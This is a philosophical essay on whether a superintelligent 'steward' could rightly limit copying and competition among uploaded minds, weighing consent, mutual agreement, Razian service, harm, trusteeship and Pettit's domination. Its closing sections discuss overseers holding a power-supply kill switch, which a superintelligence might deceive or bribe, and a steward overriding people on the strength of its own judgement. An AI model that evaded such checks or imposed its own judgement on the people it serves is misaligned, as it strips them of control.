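The minds that selection favours might be content, so it can seem presumptuous to object on their behalf. Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name "adaptive preferences", which are preferences people form because their options are poor. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox now has everything he wants, but only because he has stopped wanting them. Elster sees this as a problem for any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because those wants may have shrunk to fit what the society offers.

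In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her and thought of the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concludes that governments can't rely on what people say they are satisfied with. She proposes a list of things every person should be able to do, including play.

Three uploads might all say truthfully that they don't want any free time:

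- Anna used to love painting. As wages fell she had less and less time for it, and after some years she stopped missing it.
- Ben is one of many copies of a man who never enjoyed anything as much as his job.
- Clara wanted holidays until her employer altered her overnight to stop her asking for them.

Anna is in the fox's position, and Clara's employer has manipulated her. But Ben never wanted free time, and nobody changed him. If earlier saved states could veto such changes, as in Bostrom's safety pacts, Anna's and Clara's might well object, but Ben's would have no change to veto.

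A steward could also offer each of them a year's paid holiday. If someone keeps a preference when better options are available, it is probably not just resignation. After a few weeks Anna might be painting again, while Ben would be asking for his job back. Clara might ask for hers too, so the steward would also need her earlier state.

So Ben's love of work is not an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, and forcing him to take time off would do him no good. Nussbaum's approach would not require it, because her list is about what people are able to do, and someone able to play can still choose to work all the time. But if Ben earns only enough to cover his upkeep, he has to work all the time, and his circumstances fall short of her standard even though his preferences are sound.

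But the population has changed much as the fox did. Most of the founders wanted free time. As it became unaffordable, the share of people who wanted it shrank until hardly anyone did. The wishes a steward would consult have therefore adapted to the shortage, even though no individual Ben has. Ben's contentment is good evidence about how his life is going, but it is not evidence that a society of a million Bens is better than the one it replaced.

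Hanson argued in 1994 that growing poverty would not be bad from the point of view of the most-copied uploads, because their choice to be copied would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared them to parents who accept the expense of children. But only the minds that agree to copying make this choice, and their copies start out with the same opinion. Bostrom and Shulman think consent isn't enough protection when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A steward would have to find out how the copies felt as well as what they had agreed to.

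### The wish to control successors' values

If selection gives its products no special authority, a steward might want to choose its successors' values itself. C. S. Lewis attacked this ambition in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith examines in an essay. Lewis imagined one generation gaining the power to decide the values of every later one. He called the few people who would use this power the "conditioners". He argued that they would leave their descendants weaker, whatever machines they handed on, because they would already have determined how those machines were used. Lewis compared teachers who pass on values that they too must obey to old birds teaching young ones to fly. He compared the conditioners, who recognise no values above their own wishes, to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

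Carlsmith objects that Lewis fails to distinguish choosing who will be created from altering someone who already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Bob is also not a slave, because he can think for as long as he likes and then do what he thinks best, even if his creator predicted what that would be.

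By this standard, a limit on copying is much easier to defend than rewriting lean workers so that they enjoy games, because the limit affects which minds come to exist, while the rewriting changes minds that already do. Carlsmith allows exceptions for defence. If a Nazi is about to kill five children, he thinks it permissible to shoot the Nazi with a dart that makes him permanently kind. He takes a very different view of using it on a law-abiding neighbour who likes stacking boxes of paperclips, and a lean worker who harms nobody is much more like that neighbour.

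Choosing who will exist can still be tyrannical. Carlsmith's example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The founder who makes a million copies does much the same thing, perhaps without meaning to, so Lewis's complaint applies to founders as well as stewards.

Shulman and Bostrom defend some deliberate design of digital minds. They ask whether people may create minds that will reliably uphold certain human rights and privileges, and they give two reasons why this might be less objectionable than engineering a child. Programmers who build a mind from scratch have to give it some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. They might also be able to build it without buried inclinations that conflict with the preferences they chose. Neither reason applies well to uploads. An upload already has the preferences of the person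 who was scanned, which are an obvious default, and it has that person's buried inclinations too.

A steward could decline to influence its successors. Carlsmith accepts that this is often wise, and thinks our civilisation is nowhere near ready to use such influence well. But someone or something will still shape later values. Other people who do so are agents like the steward, with no automatic right to more influence. If nobody does so deliberately, chance and selection will shape those values, and Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer a process without foresight.

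### Why the timing matters

Before any copying, the founders have wishes about their own lives, such as wanting games, music and company, and wishes about selection, such as wanting a limit on it. After the copying, most minds in the population have wishes that selection has made common, such as wanting more machines for further copies.

A mind's wishes about its own life deserve weight, whatever produced them. If a lean worker wants to go on working, the steward has a good reason to let it. But the fact that most minds now share a wish can't justify the process that made the wish common, since that reasoning would justify any process that multiplied its own supporters. If the steward sets a limit, most later minds will probably descend from founders who wanted one, and may well approve of it. If it sets no limit, most later minds will approve of that instead. Because each policy tends to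 create a majority in its own favour, the steward can't choose between them by predicting what descendants will want.

People's wishes about selection are most informative before copying has changed who is there to ask, because nobody has yet gained votes by multiplying. Even then, earlier selection has shaped the founders' opinions, and the 999 have an interest in not being outnumbered.

The same limit can therefore serve the living or override them, depending on when it takes effect. If the steward introduces it before any copying, 999 people get what they want and one is disappointed, whereas waiting until the million copies exist would still satisfy the 999 but disappoint 1,000,001 minds. The early limit doesn't override the copies, because they never exist. The steward might have to act quickly, because a line that doubled every month would outnumber the other founders within ten months.

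Assadi makes a similar point about civilisations. Competition may change what the decision-makers value, so even if they later get the chance to stop it, the future they choose will reflect those changes. A future that the winners freely voted for would therefore not count as chosen in his sense.

The drawback of acting early is that the founders know very little about how a society of uploads will work. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific, permanent choices early on, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them, and want the long-term future to depend on careful reflection. Allowing unlimited copying could be such a choice, because the majority it creates may never want to go back. A limit on copying is easier to reverse, since the steward could hold a vote every few years, with one vote for each founder's line, and lift the limit if enough lines voted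 to do so. Giving each person a vote would reward anyone who had copied themselves illegally.

An agreement that everyone likes in advance can also become hard to keep. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. Total wealth would be so large that the last division is almost as good for the digital minds as getting everything, and may be more than 90 per cent as good for humans. Both sides therefore have reason to accept it beforehand. But humans would later be a tiny minority, and would keep only what the majority let them keep. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating a very large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold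 the agreement. This suggestion is in tension with their worry about voting-clones, because it too secures consent by creating the minds that will give it.

A steward that acts late has fewer good options. It could still protect what the 999 own and ask the lean workers whether they regret the competition, since some of them may. But if nearly all of them want it to continue, a general limit on competition would override the wishes of almost everyone alive. The steward might have some other authority to impose one, but it could no longer claim to be doing what humanity's living descendants want.

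## On what authority a steward could intervene

Suppose a steward correctly calculates that a small tax on lean workers would make the long-term future much better. A lean worker could accept the calculation and still ask what entitles the steward to collect the tax.

### Being right and having the right to rule

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) defines authority as the moral power to make an action required or forbidden by commanding it. Legitimacy is moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A steward that taxes the lean worker lacks authority if its order gives the worker no duty to pay, and lacks legitimacy if it would be wrong to seize the worker's machines for not paying. It might lack both and still be powerful enough to collect any tax it set.

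Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that they should therefore rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best whether a patient needs an operation, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, and Estlund denies that expertise can take the place of their consent.

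Estlund's reason is that people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. Even if the Pope knew God's will, Estlund thinks, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He holds that a justification for coercion has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. An objection doesn't qualify, and so carries no weight, if it comes from madness, cruelty, or a belief that one's own race should rule the others.

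Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he meant his question seriously and that some bosses can answer it. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy.

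Caplan has a point about the test. Somebody has to decide which views qualify, and a steward that decided this itself could disqualify anyone who resisted it. But his comparison shows at most that superior knowledge is a better answer than superior numbers, and both may be inadequate. A lean worker who prefers work to play is neither mad nor cruel, so its objection to the tax would presumably count.

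A steward would therefore need another source of authority, or a reason to think that knowledge can be enough after all. Bostrom and Carlsmith have written about the control of future minds, but most of the other relevant writers were writing about human governments. Applying their arguments to a steward means extending them to cases those writers never discussed.

### A mandate from the founders

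The founders could vote to give the steward its powers before anyone has made copies. Consent works much like a promise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), except that people who consent to a government also let it decide some of what they will owe later. John Locke thought political authority required consent because adults are naturally free and equal. But he thought consent could never empower a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects. On his view, even a unanimous vote by the founders wouldn't allow a steward to keep later copies poor on purpose.

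The founders can consent only for themselves. Locke held that parents can't bind their children by an agreement. A copy made the day after the vote remembers casting it, so a copy of a founder who voted for a limit on copying may seem bound by that vote. But if the one founder in a thousand who opposed the limit later fills the world with copies, all of them remember voting no. Minds that engineers design from scratch remember no vote. The mandate is therefore weakest over the minds that the limit is supposed to restrain.

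Locke's solution for later generations was tacit consent, which people give by staying in a country and enjoying its benefits. David Hume compared them to a man carried onto a ship without his agreement, who obeys the captain because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea. Hume argued that such obedience isn't consent. An upload might be worse off than the passenger, because it can't leave at all if someone else owns the machine it runs on.

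Estlund suggests a different solution, "normative consent". Suppose a friend who has just helped you a lot asks you to help clean his garage under his direction, and it would be wrong to refuse. Estlund doesn't see why wrongly refusing should free you from the duty to follow his instructions. He argues that people are similarly bound by the courts, because the world needs public justice and everyone ought to commit to some system that provides it. A copy that remembers voting no might therefore still have a duty to obey the limit, if its refusal was wrong.

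But the steward would first have to show that the refusal was wrong, which depends on how much the limit was needed. Estlund also says that normative consent creates a duty to obey but doesn't give anyone permission to use force, so the steward would need a further reason to seize a copy's machines.

The founders' wishes have more authority over the founders' own property. They could give the steward some of their machines and instruct it to run playful minds on them forever. A lean worker has no more right to those machines than to anyone else's. Such a gift can sustain a reserve, but it doesn't give the steward the power to tax people outside it.

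### Agreement to limit one another

People might also accept a limit on themselves if it binds everyone else. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that without a common power to enforce promises, even people who want peace have reason to attack first. He concluded that each person should agree to obey a ruler, provided the others do too.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herder on a common pasture gains by adding an animal, because the others bear most of the damage, so together they ruin the grazing. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

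Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" is mainly about human population, and it argues against relying on voluntary restraint. People who respond to an appeal to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it. If the tendency to respond passes from parent to child, the appeal will eventually remove that tendency from the population. Among uploads, this could happen within years.

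John Stuart Mill had given an example even closer to the uploads' problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Factory workers might all prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one, and might earn as much if everyone kept to it. But each could earn more by working ten hours while the others worked nine, so the shorter day would not last. Mill thought a law might be necessary to carry out the workers' judgement of their own interests rather than overrule it.

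This avoids Estlund's objection, because the steward doesn't have to claim it knows best. But agreement is rarely unanimous, and Hardin asked only for a majority. A majority's support can't by itself justify coercing the people who voted against it. Estlund notes that fairness alone can't give voting its authority, since tossing a coin is fair too. He thinks voting is better partly because it draws on people's judgement.

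Copies weaken that advantage. If 10,001 people each have a 51 per cent chance of being right about some question and judge it independently, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If the voters are identical copies who all reach the same conclusion, the majority will be right only 51 per cent of the time. (Estlund himself doubts that real voters are reliable enough for such a calculation to justify democracy.)

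If a family of uploads opposes a limit but would accept it if it bound everyone, the family is only hoping to escape the burden, so requiring it to comply seems fair. But mutual agreement gives the steward no authority over a family that would refuse the limit even if it bound everyone.

### Helping people follow their own reasons

In the abstract of *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes his subject as the possible justification of subjecting one's will to another's. His "service conception" makes authority depend on what it does for the people who obey. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions.

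Suppose an employer offers an upload an alteration that would help it concentrate, but the upload can't tell whether it would still love its children afterwards. The steward has followed thousands of altered uploads and bans the alterations that harmed them. Raz's "normal justification" condition holds if the upload would follow the reasons it already has better by obeying the ban than by judging for itself. His "independence" condition holds if getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself. This is plausible for brain alterations but much less so for choosing a spouse. His "dependence" condition requires the steward to base its ban on reasons that already apply to the upload, such as its love for its children.

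The dependence condition would prevent a steward from using this kind of authority as a pretext. If the steward banned a harmless alteration only to slow the growth of the lean population, it would have to show that the upload it restricted had a reason to want that growth slowed.

However, Raz treats reasons as facts that a person can be wrong about, rather than as wants, so a contented lean worker might have a reason to play without knowing it. A steward could then impose holidays on the worker and claim to be serving it. Raz also wrote that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, which seems to rule this out. Kirby argues that Raz can't claim both that obedience is compatible with relying on one's own judgement and that governments can promote goods their citizens fail to recognise. The first claim holds if subjects must have a reliable belief that the authority meets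 the conditions, and the second holds if they need not.

Placani (2021) doubts that people could meet the requirement to know, which would be much harder to meet if the authority were a superintelligence. *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority can be justified only if it corrects for the subject's own failings and obeying the expert doesn't lead to very similar problems. An upload that is bad at judging alterations may be just as bad at judging stewards.

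But people can often judge results without understanding the method, as passengers do when they trust an airline with a good safety record. An upload could make two copies of itself, have one follow the steward's advice and the other ignore it, and ask both a year later how things had gone. This would work for brain alterations but not for a policy meant to protect the next million years. *Political Authority and Expertise* also points out that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the normal justification condition as an adequate test for political authorities.

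### Preventing harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A steward following this rule couldn't stop a lean worker from giving up its own holidays, but it could stop someone from creating a copy whose life would be miserable, because the copy would be another person.

Mill applied the rule to births. He thought that creating a child without at least an ordinary chance of a desirable life was a crime against that child. He also thought that having more than a very small number of children in an overcrowded country wrongs everyone who lives by their labour, because the extra workers push wages down. He accepted that a state could forbid people to marry until they showed they could support a family. The same reasoning would justify requiring each copy of an upload to start with savings, and perhaps limiting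 the number of copies.

However, the same book contains a strong objection. Someone who wins a job or a prize deprives the other candidates of it, but Mill held that losers in an ordinary competition have no right to protection unless the winner used force or fraud. Lean workers who outbid leisured uploads for hardware seem simply to be winning a competition.

The reply depends on what happens to the losers. A disappointed candidate can apply for another job, but an upload that can't pay for a machine stops running. That is serious enough to count as harm on most views, even if everyone followed the rules of the market. This reply would support guaranteeing leisured uploads enough hardware to survive on, but not a constant share of a growing economy, since nobody is harmed merely because somebody else has grown richer.

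Carlsmith points out that people may want some control over the creation of minds for reasons unrelated to competition. They might want to stop sadists from creating minds that suffer as much as possible, or to keep dangerous technologies from anyone willing to use them. A steward with authority to do this would already have some power to inspect new minds, but authority to check for cruelty or danger would not extend to traits such as a lack of interest in music.

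### Holding unclaimed resources in trust

A steward might avoid taking anything from anyone by controlling only what nobody owns yet. Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can come to own part of nature by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He also said that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. On that view, an agent that burned a galaxy just to reach the next one sooner would have no right to the galaxy.

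Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable. It could then send out colonists who had a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and gave the same desire to any minds they created. Locke's condition offers a reason why a steward might be entitled to hold space back, though neither of Bostrom's steps depends on it.

If resources are finite, the condition, read strictly, forbids anyone from taking anything, as Robert Nozick (1974) explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Whoever takes the last good piece leaves nothing for the next person, so that taking is forbidden. The person before then left nothing that the last taker could rightfully take, so that taking is forbidden too, and so on back to the first. Nozick instead allowed taking that leaves others no worse off than they would be without it. A trustee could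 also give everyone a fixed share. If a thousand founders' families could each claim a thousandth of the reachable galaxies, a family that made a million copies would have to divide its thousandth among them.

A lean worker might also ask who appointed the steward as trustee, since the steward doesn't own space any more than the worker does. But the steward doesn't need to own space to protect it, just as someone who finds a lost child's savings can stop a stranger from spending them without having any right to the money. The comparison is weaker if nobody knows who the eventual owners will be, and weaker still if the steward's decisions determine who they are.

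### Knowledge of what is good

A steward might claim that it knows a world of conscious, playful minds is better than a world of drudgery, and that this is important enough to override everyone's objections. Estlund's argument applies directly, because reasonable people could deny that the steward knows this.

Carlsmith also argues that people with similar values may agree about everyday cases yet disagree completely when someone pursues those values as far as possible. Classical utilitarians want to create happiness as well as prevent suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both would give to charity, but with control of the universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and a negative utilitarian might leave it empty. Yudkowsky thinks repeating one perfect experience forever would be worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would accept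 that future. A steward with slightly mistaken values could therefore do enormous damage while believing it was right, and the more power it had, the smaller the mistake that could cause such damage.

Knowledge can still play a part in a procedure that people have other reasons to accept. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even if it is mistaken, but it would not if trials were no better than chance at finding the guilty. A steward could act as an expert witness, publishing its forecasts and answering questions about them while somebody else decided. If its advice was as good as it claimed, people would often take it.

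### Four test cases

The following cases separate the grounds from one another.

- In the regretted race, a hundred families of uploads have given up their free time because the others did. All of them want a legal limit on working hours, but any family that kept to one alone would go out of business.
- In the crowded minority, a million lean workers love their jobs. A thousand leisured uploads live among them and lose hardware every year because the lean workers outbid them.
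- In the contented world, everyone alive works all the time and is glad to. If the steward reserved some hardware, playful minds would come to exist on it. Otherwise they never will.
- In the silent world, the successors run a rich economy but are probably not conscious. They refuse to give up any hardware for minds that are.

Every entry in the table is an extension of a source's argument, since none of the sources discusses these exact cases.

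| Ground | Regretted race | Crowded minority | Contented world | Silent world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' mandate | Strong if the families were founders | Covers what the founders gave for leisure | Weak, since everyone alive disagrees | Fairly strong if no other conscious person has a say |
| Mutual agreement | Strong | None over the unwilling majority | None, since nobody asks for a limit | None, since the successors refuse |
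| Service to people's own reasons | Strong if they can check the results | Only if the majority has a duty to leave room | Only if people have reasons they don't see | Unclear whether they have reasons at all |
| Preventing harm | Some, because each family's hours hurt the rest | Covers survival but not a constant share | None, since nobody is worse off | None, unless someone can suffer |
| Trusteeship | Covers unclaimed resources only | Covers a share of new territory | Can keep options open for a time | Strong if only conscious beings can own things |
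| Knowledge of the good | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | May be enough if there is nobody to wrong |

In the regretted race, the families' agreement gives the steward almost all the authority it needs. The other grounds matter mainly if a few families later change their minds.

The minority being crowded out has a claim to survive, and meeting it would take few resources. If each upload needs one machine, a reserve for a thousand leisured uploads takes about 0.1 per cent of the total. Keeping their share constant would go beyond preventing harm, but with the yields assumed in the earlier tax example, it would take a tax of only about 0.02 per cent. The lean majority could fairly object that it had never agreed to this tax, though so small a tax might give it little reason for indignation.

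Intervention is much harder to justify in the contented world. Many philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nothing is worse for a mind that never exists. Others think the loss of countless good lives is terrible even if nobody suffers it. A steward that accepted the second view would have a reason to create playful minds, but it wouldn't obviously have a right to take hardware from people who disagreed. Keeping some unclaimed resources unused would be easier to justify, because nobody would lose anything they already have. But a steward couldn't justify holding those resources forever for the sake of minds that would exist only if it decided to create them.

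In the silent world, the steward may not need authority. Authority applies only to those who can have duties or be wronged, and a gardener doesn't need it to pull up weeds. Bostrom suggests restricting the ownership rights of agents that aren't eudaemonic, which would make sense here. He doesn't want to eliminate them all, because many would be harmless and some useful.

But the steward could be wrong about who is conscious. If there are a billion successors and a one in ten chance that all of them are conscious, deleting them would kill 100 million people in expectation. Some philosophers also think that having goals of one's own is enough to matter morally, even without feelings. The steward could reasonably set aside unused machines for conscious minds, but it would need far better evidence before switching anyone off.

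### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) raises a problem that remains even if one of these grounds succeeds. Pettit holds that one person dominates another if the first can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests. A slave whose master never gives an unwelcome order is still a slave, because the master could give one tomorrow. The slave also has reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him, even if the master has never punished anyone.

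Other philosophers have applied this idea to a friendly superintelligence. A steward that could switch off any upload would dominate all of them, however gently it behaved. Hobbes's solution is especially open to this objection, because his ruler promises nothing to the people who agree to obey. Locke thought it absurd that people would escape polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of lions.

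The steward's makers might reply that they had fixed its motives so that it could never want to harm anyone. On Pettit's account, this wouldn't be enough if the steward still had the power to harm people. That may be too strict, since an agent that can never want to interfere may not be able to interfere at will. But the uploads would have to take the makers' word for it, and if the makers had misunderstood what was good for people, fixing the steward's motives would make the mistake permanent.

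A better reply is that there would still be domination without a steward. The thousand leisured uploads would be at the mercy of a million lean workers, and any upload that rented its hardware at the mercy of its landlord. Pettit thinks that laws can restrain private masters without creating a new one, if the people who live under them can effectively challenge what the government does. The question is whether anyone could effectively challenge a steward.

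### What would make a steward answerable

The steward's authority could rest on consent that people can renew or withdraw. For example, its powers could lapse every ten years unless the founders' families voted to extend them. If the steward only promised to respect the result, people would still depend on its goodwill, so somebody else would need the means to remove it. Five independent bodies might control the power supply to its machines, with any three able to cut it off. This would help only if the steward couldn't deceive or bribe them, which would be hard to ensure with a superintelligence.

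Selection can also affect the votes to renew the steward's authority. The families that vote in fifty years may want different things from the families that voted first, even if no family has gained votes by copying. A steward meant to resist that change would then need the approval of the changed electorate.

A right to leave would answer Hume's objection that a passenger who can't leave a ship hasn't consented to its captain's rule. But an upload would need somewhere to go and a machine to run on there, both of which the steward could guarantee. Leavers could also found an untaxed colony that outgrew the society they had left, a danger that led Bostrom to think only a singleton could control selection. If they have to take the steward's basic laws with them, as Bostrom's colonists do, they haven't really left. As a compromise, the steward could let them set their own rules within fixed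 borders, which would free them from most of its policies but leave them under its power.

A right of appeal comes closest to what Pettit asks for. Anyone the steward taxed or refused permission to copy themselves could challenge the decision before a court that could overturn it. The court would need a way to enforce its rulings and advisers able to follow the steward's reasoning, probably AI systems that the steward had not built. Jurors don't have to be cleverer than the lawyers, so a court might work even if its members were much less intelligent than the steward. But nobody has tested this with a gap as large as that between a person and a superintelligence.

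Reversible measures limit the damage if everything else fails. Bostrom says a singleton need not ban novelty, because it could step in later if some development turned out badly. By the same reasoning, a steward could pause an upload and keep its file instead of deleting it, or delay a colony instead of forbidding it. But delay can cause permanent losses, since distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Pettit would also point out that the steward, like any master, would still decide whether to undo its mistakes.

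Another approach would be to have no master. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be "a generally diffused moral code" that included provisions for its own enforcement. If almost every mind refused to trade with anyone who made locust-like agents, nobody would have the power to interfere at will, so minds would have no ruler to flatter. This would work best where most minds already wanted the limit. It could also be oppressive, since an upload that had offended everyone would have no court to appeal to. Mill feared the pressure of public opinion as much as the power of governments.

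Each of these safeguards would make it easier for the people a steward governed to stop it. A steward that accepted the safeguards could enforce the limit in the regretted race for as long as the families wanted the limit. In the contented world, it would lose its next vote, and no one alive would regret its removal.
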